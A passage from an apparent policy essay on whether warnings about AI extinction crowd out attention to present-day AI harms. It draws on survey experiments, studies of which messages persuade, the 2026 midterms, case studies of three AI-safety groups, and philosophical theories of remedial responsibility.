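| Study | What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
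| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so even if all the effects were zero, three or four would probably have been significant by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for the number of hypotheses tested.

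The rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is the only result in the table that remains significant after the correction, and it supports the view that the pool of public attention can grow. People who read about extinction became slightly more inclined to think AI could also cause immediate harm. Study 3 found a smaller rise that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that their question about capability mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately from Study 2 onwards.

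The result most favourable to the critics comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. The adjusted p-value narrowly missed the cut-off. Study 3 repeated the question and found a rise of 0.11. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of nearly 0.2 is still possible among Americans, but a fall of 0.4 is unlikely. Study 3 had no British participants, so the Study 2 result might conceivably hold in Britain.

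In Study 3, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely. The University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, stressed in its announcement that respondents clearly distinguished between abstract scenarios and tangible problems. If people keep the two subjects apart in this way, that would help explain why a warning about one had so little effect on their opinion of the other.

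Still, the experiments were a fairly weak test of whether public attention is fixed. A participant could give both dangers the highest rating, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move something else off it. The participants who read about extinction did not lose a story about bias that they would otherwise have read. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in earlier rounds to rank harms, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. The article is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care much less about bias, but some critics make a different claim, that coverage of extinction displaces coverage of present-day harms.

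An earlier experiment more strongly supported the view that the two causes help each other. In a four-week course project in late 2023, Friedrich surveyed students and drew some of them to think more about AI safety. Those students then reported more support for solving the problems that concern AI ethicists. Students who worried more about one cause's issues also tended to worry more about the other's, though that correlation would also appear if some people simply dislike AI. Students may also react differently from the wider public.

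### What legislatures and funders did

The events of spring 2023 give some evidence about how legislators spend their time and whom foundations fund, which opinion surveys cannot show. The pause letter and the extinction statement suddenly made extreme AI risk front-page news. If the total amount of attention were fixed, present-day harms should have received less of it in the months that followed.

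Public interest in AI ethicists did not obviously drop after that spring. Google searches for most of the well-known ones and their organisations stayed about as common or rose, and Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, a co-author of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, gained Twitter followers faster. A simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, which controls for general interest in AI, links each rise in searches about extinction to small changes in other searches. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Most of the other changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The model cannot rule out that something else, such as a new product, drove several kinds of search at once.

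President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous models. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. In 2025 California's legislature passed a law on companion chatbots in the same session as a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. An executive order can run to many pages and a legislature can pass many bills, so we would not expect either cause to crowd out the other much in these settings.

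A summit can cover only a few subjects. At the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme AI risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said beforehand that they did not mean to belittle bias or job loss, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle these better. This is the argument for a division of labour, and here it determined the agenda. That may have been reasonable for a two-day international meeting, but it depended on those other processes and governments actually dealing with the problems left to them.

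Funders continued to support work on present-day harms after the pause letter. The Ford Foundation made new grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and to DAIR in August 2023, and that November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work of this kind. Some of those decisions may have been under way before the letter. Foundations that disliked the new emphasis on extinction may also have given some of the money to balance it.

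All this evidence is limited because nobody knows what would have happened in 2023 without the warnings. ChatGPT had appeared only a few months earlier and was drawing attention to every question about AI. Present-day harms might have received even more attention if extinction had stayed out of the news. The evidence still counts against the strongest form of the charge, that talk of extinction leaves politicians and donors with little time for anything else.

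### Which warnings move people to act

AI-safety campaigners have their own reason to care how the two causes affect each other, because most people say they are worried about losing control of AI but few do anything about it. Two recent studies suggest that extinction is a poor topic to open with, whether or not it is honest to use job loss to draw people in.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw a given message about three times. Having to choose prevents people from calling everything important, as they can with ordinary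 ratings.

On average, the theme of jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. The messages about children performed well whatever their wording. Mental health had a low average largely because of one message, about someone who found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can change the ranking.

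Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why extinction is a weak message. People push away reminders of their own death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They also remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine losing a child. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through three years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

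The survey recorded which messages respondents found most compelling, but did not measure action. These answers may not predict behaviour, because people in the focus groups cared deeply about losing their jobs but seldom thought of it as a political matter, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility. Respondents also had to choose between messages, so the ranking cannot show whether a campaign about jobs would harm or help one about extinction.

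Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Its trial, published in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index rates each harm relative to the most effective one, so the 14 is probably not the percentage of people who would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

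The two studies' findings are similar on extinction but differ on much of the rest. Jobs ranked first in the American survey but were only moderately effective in the British trial, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental harm. The news also affected responses. More of Social Change Lab's participants brought up child safety in their own words in the week when the scandal over Grok's sexualised images peaked.

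Extinction may not stay at the bottom, either. Both studies predate the summer of 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction went viral. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported it and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. People reading about extinction in an online survey see no such expert vouching for the warning. AI-safety groups are also trying more familiar messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley that taught people who make videos about romance novels or tech tips how to talk about rogue AI.

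### Starting from ordinary worries

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, presents the case for starting with issues other than extinction. It describes a protest in San Francisco that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, some of whom carried signs that few passers-by would have understood. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, says the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy calls these issues symptoms of a few investors and executives holding great power and answering to nobody. John Sherman, who campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, similarly wants to "take side roads to get to the destination".

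Some campaigners already combine the two causes. PauseAI's *Communication strategy* tells members to acknowledge deepfakes, job loss and surveillance, and to say that such harms will get worse. The group held its London march of February 2026 with Pull the Plug, which focuses on existing harms. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, about 300 people came, making it the largest protest ever solely about AI's risks. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, but the difference in numbers helps to explain why Sherman wants to talk to the neighbours of data centres.

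Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the strategy could succeed and still fail to reduce extreme AI risk. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warns that safety advocates are mobilising political forces they cannot control. According to Transformer's more detailed report of the objection, a movement that takes up everybody's complaint becomes an "omnicause", and when politicians write a law, they include the demands that draw crowds and drop the one about extinction. Leicht also thinks AI safety's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

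McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever takes part will shape the result. Both arguments assume that clauses compete for space in legislation. They disagree about whether a small group does better by defending its own clause or by joining a larger coalition that might get it passed. Transformer adds that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so measures against it may need support from other causes to get into a bill at all.

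The best evidence that concern about present-day harms leads people to AI safety would be that those who join because of their jobs or children later support strict limits on advanced AI. Neither of the message studies followed people long enough to test this. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, and that group's opinions on extinction would be a useful start, but their article discusses how reading about extinction affects concern about immediate harms. The former PauseAI campaigner hoped artists would come to support such limits, but did not see this happen. Social Change Lab itself wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests against particular AI harms "remain disparate and localized".

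Data centres' water use, the harm that performed best in Britain, may also be the worst one to build on. People who object to it will probably be satisfied by a rule about water, which would do nothing to make AI models safer. Masley also found many false statistics on the subject. Child safety is more closely connected to extreme AI risk, since a law that made companies test chatbots and report failures would appeal to AI-safety groups for the same reasons as the incident-reporting bill. Britain's Online Safety Act owed much to public anger over the death of a teenager who had seen harmful posts on social media, and ministers have since extended it well beyond that problem. So a narrow concern can lead to a broad law, although this one still concerns what people encounter online.

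Andrew Ng, who made the comparison with overpopulation on Mars, considers the approach opportunistic. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, published by Ng's education company, Ng responds to a large British study of messages, almost certainly Social Change Lab's. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI and then spread one-sided claims about warfare, jobs or the environment. Ng thinks this leads to bad laws, and supported a White House plan to override state laws that limit AI development.

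In its appeal for funds, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab openly promised evidence that AI-safety campaigners could use immediately. Ng's charge, like the charge of dishonesty, is fair only against a group that does not really care about the harms it names. The message studies also left out the damage such a charge could do. Their participants read a warning without anyone replying to it, but in a real campaign someone as well known as Ng would tell them that the people issuing the warning had picked their worry from a list.

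### The 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 looked like a test of these ideas with real voters. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by political committees concerned with AI, with $27.9 million from committees that favour lighter regulation and $44.4 million from those that newspapers call pro-safety. The main industry network lost all three competitive races it chose. Two pro-safety groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to defeat 11 candidates between them (counting twice those whom both opposed), and all of them lost.

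Most of those candidates were Republicans, in a year when their party lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats. As Gage says, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. The record of Public First, a network that Anthropic helped to fund with $40 million, suggests that the wave mattered more. It supported candidates from both parties, and the four Democrats whom Gage names all won, while only one of the five Republicans did. Guardrails Alliance also helped to defeat one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. The wave doesn't explain his loss, but a single race is weak evidence.

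Even if the money clearly had an effect, we would not know which warning had worked. Gage sorts the committees by their donors and beliefs, and "pro-safety" covers two quite different groups. Public First's backers think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance object mainly to who controls AI, and Guardrails says its goal is to make the industry's money "politically toxic". A victory for Guardrails would therefore be poor evidence about whether warnings of extinction work.

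The donors' beliefs are also an unreliable guide to what voters saw. Public First's two committees, "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values", do not mention AI in their names. Political committees can attack an opponent on any subject, and in 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's main committee spent heavily on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Unless we know what each advertisement said and who saw it, we cannot tell from the results whether child safety, job loss or extinction persuaded anybody.

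Local votes on data centres are easier to interpret, because each measure asked voters a direct question. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. That question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer. To tell these concerns apart, a campaign would have to send different advertisements to randomly chosen households in the same district and later ask residents which laws they wanted.

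## What happened when AI-safety groups took up or dropped a present-day harm

Taking on a present-day harm can change an organisation. After a year of auditing hiring software, the eight researchers might have lost their focus on deceptive AI, or gained skills and allies. Three campaign groups have worked on present-day harms. The Future of Life Institute has worked on autonomous weapons since the 2010s and took up AI companions in 2026. ControlAI, which does much of its lobbying in Britain, campaigned against deepfakes for about seven months and then concentrated on the risk of human extinction. Encode, an American group, began with biased algorithms and moved towards advanced AI.

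For each of the three groups, this section describes which harm it chose, who was already working on it, what the group added, what changed as a result, and what happened to the group's original work. The answers are tentative because three groups is a small sample, the groups presumably picked issues that suited them, and much of the evidence is their own account of their successes.

### The institute and the older disarmament groups

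Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, began in London in April 2013, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*. The Future of Life Institute was founded a year later. By April 2018, Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted 26 countries in favour of a ban and thought diplomats could conclude a treaty by the end of 2019. The coalition later grew to 118 organisations in 59 countries, according to its *Only a new ban treaty will prevent a future of killer robots*.

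The institute mainly added publicity and the authority of AI researchers. In 2015 it organised an open letter in which researchers called for a ban, and in 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people down. Some people who feared superintelligence disapproved. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* mentions a complaint that the film distracted people from the real risk, AI that improves itself without limit. AI ethicists similarly complain that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present-day harms.

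In November 2020, Anthony Aguirre, now president of the Future of Life Institute, answered people who doubted that AI-safety groups should work on autonomous weapons. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020) argues that a treaty on these weapons would be practice for governing far more capable AI. In both cases rivals race each other, governments keep secrets, and people may be unable to predict or control what they have built. Many bodies that write rules for AI leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part. Aguirre thought agreement with military powers would be easiest to reach on autonomous weapons, because the public disliked the weapons and few companies yet profited from them.

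A sceptic asked whether the landmine treaty had taught anyone much about governing AI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison, and that people had learned something from it. The sceptic also predicted that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. This prediction seems to have been right. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine.

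Aguirre also argues that some of these weapons would be weapons of mass destruction, because one person could use them to kill thousands without an army. If a small armed drone costs $100, half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, far less than developing a nuclear bomb. The sceptic replied that drones this cheap can fly only about 100 metres, and that most people are indoors at any given time. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they could contribute to a catastrophe. One of its conditions for a global catastrophe is that drones cost less than $1 each, a hundredth of Aguirre's figure.

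Aguirre's strongest argument is probably the one about war. Autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives, but they might also react to each other too quickly for anyone to step in, and so make nuclear war more likely. They cost lives overall if

d × N > L

where d is the rise in the chance of nuclear war, N is the number of people such a war would kill, and L is the number of lives the weapons save. If they save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, a rise of 1 in 20,000 is enough to cancel the benefit.

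The sceptic thought L could be much larger. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. Aguirre cites estimates of 0.5 to 20 per cent for the chance of nuclear war over the next few decades, and puts the deaths at 1 to 7 billion. To offset the lives saved, the weapons would have to raise the chance of nuclear war from 0.5 to about 0.57 per cent at the low end of both ranges, or from 20 to 20.01 per cent at the high end.

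The two also disagree about whether the chance would rise. The sceptic expected leaders to escalate less often if fewer soldiers died in the first clash, while *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* argues that leaders will start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers die. Both effects are plausible, and neither side measured them. But the rise needed is small enough that someone worried about extreme risk could reasonably take the subject seriously.

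One could still object that disarmament is somebody else's job. Aguirre answers that only a few organisations were working hard on it. A list of 118 members suggests there were more, though many of them may have done little beyond adding their names.

### What thirteen years of campaigning achieved

The older organisations did most of the diplomatic work. They followed the formal United Nations talks from their start in 2016, pressed governments for proposals and kept count of supporters. They now also treat the institute as a partner. In September 2026 the institute sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* had called the November review conference a chance to launch negotiations.

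Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations at the conference and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia also left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

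An earlier round of talks had already weakened the text. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained in September that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentioned design and development, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. AI researchers know more about these matters than most diplomats, so the final wording reflected little of the institute's special expertise.

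Thirteen years after the coalition began, there is no treaty for the institute or the older groups to take credit for, which counts against Aguirre's hope for an easy victory. The talks may still have been useful practice, since anyone who wants a treaty on superintelligence now has a recent example of how one military power can stop negotiations.

There is little sign that the weapons campaign displaced the institute's work on extreme AI risk. Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, notes in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) that its first grants included some for present-day questions about AI's economic and legal effects. Krakovna would have been very happy at the time if the media had stopped writing about superintelligence altogether. Five years later the institute published the pause letter, so its public concern with superintelligence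 grew while it was also campaigning against weapons.

### AI companions in Florida

The institute's work on AI companions is much newer. *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life* (Hardin, 2026) announced two joint projects on 9 March 2026. One is the form for parents, teachers and others to report harm from a chatbot. The other is a course to teach crisis counsellors to recognise when a chatbot has contributed to someone's distress or dependence. The institute called this the first formal partnership of its kind between a governor's office and a leading AI-safety organisation.

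Many people were already working on the problem when the institute took it up. Common Sense Media, a charity that examines whether digital media are safe for children, had begun studying companion chatbots in September 2024, according to The Alligator. In December 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI bill of rights for Florida. Central Florida Public Media (2025) reported that Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming involved with a Character.AI chatbot, spoke in support of it.

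The Future of Life Institute did bring some relevant knowledge, since one of its founders, Meia Chita-Tegmark, is an expert on child development and on how people interact with AI. But a state can set up a complaints system without help from an AI-safety group, as Pennsylvania apparently did when it created a task force, complaint form and hotline for chatbots that may be practising a profession without a licence.

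The partnership has had few visible results so far. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no reports that either the form or the course had launched. DeSantis's bill, which would have required parents' consent before children could use companion chatbots, passed the state Senate but failed in the House (FSU College of Law, *AI Governance*). It stalled again in a special session, where the Speaker argued that AI policy belonged to the federal government (WPTV, *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*).

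Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has been more active. In April he began investigating OpenAI over suspected harm to minors and said that AI should not lead to "an existential crisis or our ultimate demise", according to Jacksonville Today's *Florida's attorney general launches probe into OpenAI* (2026). By September he wanted criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes, as Perry reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The institute would hope for a prosecutor who talks about dead teenagers and humanity's demise together, but nothing shows that he got the idea from it.

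The partnership does not seem to have distracted the institute from superintelligence either. Later in March, the institute publicised a call from scientists, religious leaders and artists to prohibit superintelligence.

### ControlAI gives up deepfakes

ControlAI worked on extinction risk before it took up deepfakes. In 2023 it campaigned around Britain's AI Safety Summit, and its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists among its achievements a speech in which the prime minister recognised AI as a major extinction risk. Its next campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024, according to its *Campaign against Deepfakes*.

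Victims' charities, women's groups and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA were already fighting deepfakes. ControlAI contributed a plan to ban them across the whole supply chain, which would apply to the companies whose models make the images as well as the people who post them. It drafted bills for Britain and the United States and won public support from 64 British legislators. A motion in the Scottish Parliament praised the group.

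It is harder to say who led the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. ControlAI says it "spearheaded" the international coalition behind the campaign. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says the institute launched the campaign in February 2024 and lists ControlAI as a supporter. Both accounts may be partly true, but they show that a group's own list of achievements is weak evidence of what it did.

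Lawmakers later acted on deepfakes, but not as ControlAI had proposed. The Take It Down Act and the new British offence target people who make or publish the images and the platforms that host them, not the developer of the underlying model. Victims' groups and public anger could easily have led to both laws without ControlAI.

The person who devised ControlAI's present strategy attributes the change of direction to money. The group first ran short campaigns to get its funding started, then raised enough for a sustained campaign on extinction. It began that campaign with traditional methods, but their results were unclear, so it turned to briefing lawmakers directly about extinction. Experts had advised the group to talk to politicians about current issues instead, because extinction would sound too strange, but the strategist now says those experts were wrong.

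ControlAI's *Superintelligence Campaign* began in June 2024, the month its deepfake campaign ended. By early 2026, after a little more than a year of direct briefings, 112 British lawmakers had backed the group's call for binding regulation. That January, the House of Lords held two debates that touched on extinction or a ban on superintelligence. The campaign gained eight or nine supporters a month, compared with about nine for the deepfake policy. Winning support over extinction risk therefore doesn't seem to have been much harder, although the group may have had more money and staff by then.

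A critic doubted that the signatures meant much, counting only 35 of the 112 signatories as members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats. The critic looked up five of them and found one who had spoken about superintelligence. The others had said nothing about AI, or had talked about deepfakes, Grok or data centres. Some politicians may sign a statement about extinction because they dislike AI for more familiar reasons.

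Another critic thought the deepfake campaign had exaggerated the problem, and guessed that ControlAI's real aim was to slow AI down. The strategist denied that the campaign was misleading. The critic offered no proof of bad faith, but a group that campaigns on a harm for seven months and then leaves will find this suspicion hard to dispel. The victims still had a campaign after ControlAI moved on. *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024) announced two new members of the coalition that August, after ControlAI had left.

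### Encode moves towards extreme risk

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, at 15, to fight a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of algorithms in the state's justice system. The Williams Record reports that she worked with the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and others, and that they stopped it. Because the measure had several opponents, it is hard to tell from the result how much Encode contributed. The group, then called Encode Justice, grew into a network of 1,000 young volunteers who worked on bias, privacy and surveillance.

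Revanur explained the change of direction in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. In 2020 she thought the main danger was that courts and governments would trust AI that wasn't good enough. Friends who worried about catastrophic risk argued with her but did little to change her mind. ChatGPT came out during her first year at college, and using such systems every day convinced her that she had badly underestimated them. She now fears that society is underestimating them too.

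Encode also gave up its volunteer network and became a professional lobby, because Revanur found it hard to turn the efforts of unpaid students into political results. In California it co-sponsored a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, which the governor vetoed, and its successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols, and protects whistleblowers.

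Revanur says that Encode's hard bargaining was the main reason SB 53 covers models that a company uses internally before releasing them. This is the most specific claim of influence any of the three groups makes, and it is plausible, because California lets a bill's co-sponsors join the negotiations. She also acknowledges that the bill lost its requirement for outside audits, that legislators were already uneasy about newer models, and that the governor's own experts had recommended much of what remained.

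Encode still works on child safety, and it invites bereaved parents and established child-protection groups to speak for themselves. Revanur describes mothers, musicians and conservatives as part of the coalition that has so far stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws. Those laws include SB 53, so allies who joined over chatbots or voice cloning have helped protect a law on catastrophic risk. No other case gives better evidence that work on a present-day harm can strengthen work on extreme risk.

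Allies also make demands. When a partner asks Encode to support a child-safety bill, Encode's general counsel checks how the bill would affect free speech, and the group declines to support bills that would restrict it too much. Without such limits, an AI-safety organisation could end up letting its allies set its agenda.

Encode's lobbying has largely shifted from its original focus, criminal-justice algorithms, to advanced AI, although courts kept using those algorithms after ChatGPT appeared. If this is mission drift, it was towards extreme risk. Revanur presents the shift as a considered change of mind. People generally describe changes they approve of this way, but her reason is specific and fits the timing.

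### What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | Who was there first | What the group added | What changed | Its original work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, weapons | Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and a large coalition | Researchers' authority, a film, a forum | No treaty, talks continue to 2028 | Continued and grew |
| Future of Life Institute, AI companions | Parents, Common Sense Media, the governor | Advice on a form and a course | No launch reported | Continued |
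| ControlAI, deepfakes | Victims' charities, women's groups, actors | A plan to make developers liable | New laws, but on a different model | Resumed in June 2024 |
| Encode, from bias to advanced AI | Civil-rights and child-safety groups | Lobbying skill and coordination | SB 53, with its cover for internal use | Largely replaced |

In every case, other people had taken up the harm before the AI-safety group did, and the group could help with only part of the cause. Its contribution is easiest to see where it had a specific technical proposal, such as making developers liable for deepfakes or covering models that companies use internally.

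None of the three groups stopped working on extreme AI risk to take on a present-day harm, which is some evidence against the fear of mission drift. But the sample would miss any group that had drifted completely, because it would now look like a children's charity or a digital-rights group, and nobody would think to list it as an AI-safety organisation.

The groups also kept some of their allies. SAG-AFTRA joined the campaign against deepfakes and later signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside the institute and ControlAI. The union might have signed anyway, since its members have their own reasons to fear AI.

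The groups differ most in why they changed course. Revanur changed her mind about what AI could do. ControlAI finally had the resources for a sustained campaign on extinction risk. The institute mostly added new subjects without dropping old ones, which is easier with a staff of more than 35 than with a team of eight.

All three are also campaign groups, and a campaigner can move from one bill to another in a few weeks. The eight researchers would have to learn employment law, get access to an employer's data and perhaps hire specialists before they could audit anything. Leaving after a year would waste much of that effort, so they would face more pressure to stay than ControlAI did.

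## When a present-day harm becomes an AI body's responsibility

ControlAI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute chose which present-day harms to take up, but organisations can also acquire duties they did not choose. If the eight researchers were the only people who could explain why the hiring software ranks women low, they might owe the applicants some help, even though they never promised any and had no part in building the program. Philosophers have studied duties like this mostly by asking which countries should relieve poverty or take in refugees.

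### Six connections to a harm

The political philosopher David Miller (2001), in *Distributing Responsibilities*, asked who should put a bad situation right when several parties could. Miller calls this duty remedial responsibility. As Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, explains, it is separate from blame, because you may have to clean up a mess you did not make. On Miller's theory, a party acquires the duty through one or more of six connections to the harm:

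- It is morally to blame.
- The harm counts as its doing even if blame would be out of place, as when a clumsy gardener spoils a flower bed.
- It was among the causes.
- It benefits from the harm.
- It is able to put things right.
- It belongs to the same community as the people who suffer.

A vendor that built the hiring software carelessly would be to blame for the harm. An employer who bought it in good faith would have helped cause the harm, and a man who got a job because the software marked down a better-qualified woman would have benefited from it. The eight researchers' only connection to the harm is that they could help.

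In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins adapts one of Miller's examples to show how the connections combine. A hurt mountaineer needs help getting down. If the injury is serious, the strongest climber should go, in case he needs carrying. If it is slight, his closest friend may be the right person. If one teammate caused the accident, is his sister and is also very strong, three connections favour choosing her. Collins suggests that the burden of helping may weaken some connections more than others. Someone at fault may have to accept a considerable burden, while someone who merely happens to be able to help can more easily refuse. This matters to the researchers because a year of auditing would be a much greater burden than a week of advice.

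Miller writes, in a passage that Butt quotes, that "there is no algorithm" for weighing the connections, so we have to rely on our intuitions. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that a state could cause suffering elsewhere and still escape the duty to relieve it. Similarly, an AI company could escape responsibility if a charity's skill at testing models counted for more than the company's fault. The charity would then end up repairing the company's products for free.

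### The lifeguard

*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) gives the example of a swimmer who gets into trouble off a crowded beach. Everyone there has a duty to save the swimmer, but if hundreds of people rush in, they will get in each other's way and more may drown. Appointing a lifeguard works better. The lifeguard then has a special duty to do what everyone had a general duty to do, and the others should normally stay out of the water unless the lifeguard is clearly and grossly incompetent.

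This is a good defence of leaving present-day harms to existing institutions. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already has the job of protecting the rejected applicants, and eight amateurs might get in its way. Goodin, in *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, also argues that we have a duty to let others do their duty, and that we owe it mainly to the people those others are supposed to help. His argument gives some support to critics who want a civil-rights group to lead.

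However, appointing a lifeguard does not cancel everyone else's duty. Goodin writes that a person whose protector proves unwilling or unable to act becomes the "residual responsibility" of all. He compares this to a hospital patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error. All the doctors on staff are then responsible for the patient, although the duty belongs to no particular one of them.

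Goodin says that if a state cannot protect its people, others should help it or reorganise it, but he does not conclude that they should take over permanently. He also thinks one of our more important duties is to organise political action so that the whole community, not just us, does what is needed. For the researchers, that could mean pressing Congress to restore the commission's work on hiring software.

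In Goodin's comparison, a lawyer may press a client's case as hard as possible only if everyone else has a lawyer too. By the same reasoning, an AI-safety organisation can concentrate on extinction in good conscience only if somebody competent is protecting the people whom today's systems harm. An organisation that wants to specialise must make sure they have that protection.

### Five tests

Miller and Goodin were not writing about AI organisations. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, argues that churches can bear remedial responsibilities as well as nations, and suggests that a shared profession may also matter. It is a further step, and an open one to dispute, to apply these theories to an AI charity, a public institute or a company. Doing so suggests five tests:

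1. **Cause:** did the body help to cause the harm, or does it profit from it?
2. **Competence:** can it do something about the harm that hardly anyone else can?
3. **Failure:** has the institution responsible for the harm proved unwilling or unable to deal with it?
4. **Early form:** is the harm a smaller version of an extreme AI risk, or a step towards one?
5. **Mandate:** do the body's founding purpose, its funders or the law give it this job?

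Four of the five tests adapt Miller's connections and Goodin's idea of assigned duties. The early-form test instead follows from the purpose of an AI-safety organisation, which already has reason to study a present-day harm that could grow into a catastrophe.

The tests should carry different weights. A body that wrongfully caused a harm has a duty to help even if it fails the other four. Competence and regulatory failure matter mostly in combination. A body has little duty to act if a capable regulator is already using people with the same rare skill, or if the regulator is failing but the body has nothing to offer. Williams similarly argues in *Ranking Agents of Justice* that capacity alone is too simple a basis for deciding who should act when a state fails in its duties.

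### When everyone thinks someone else has it

The failure test is hard to apply because organisations often don't know what others are doing. In one online exchange about AI policy, somebody asked whether an idea would be better left to the groups already working on AI governance. Another participant replied that nobody seemed to have mapped these groups' "areas of responsibility", the areas they did not want, and the gaps between them.

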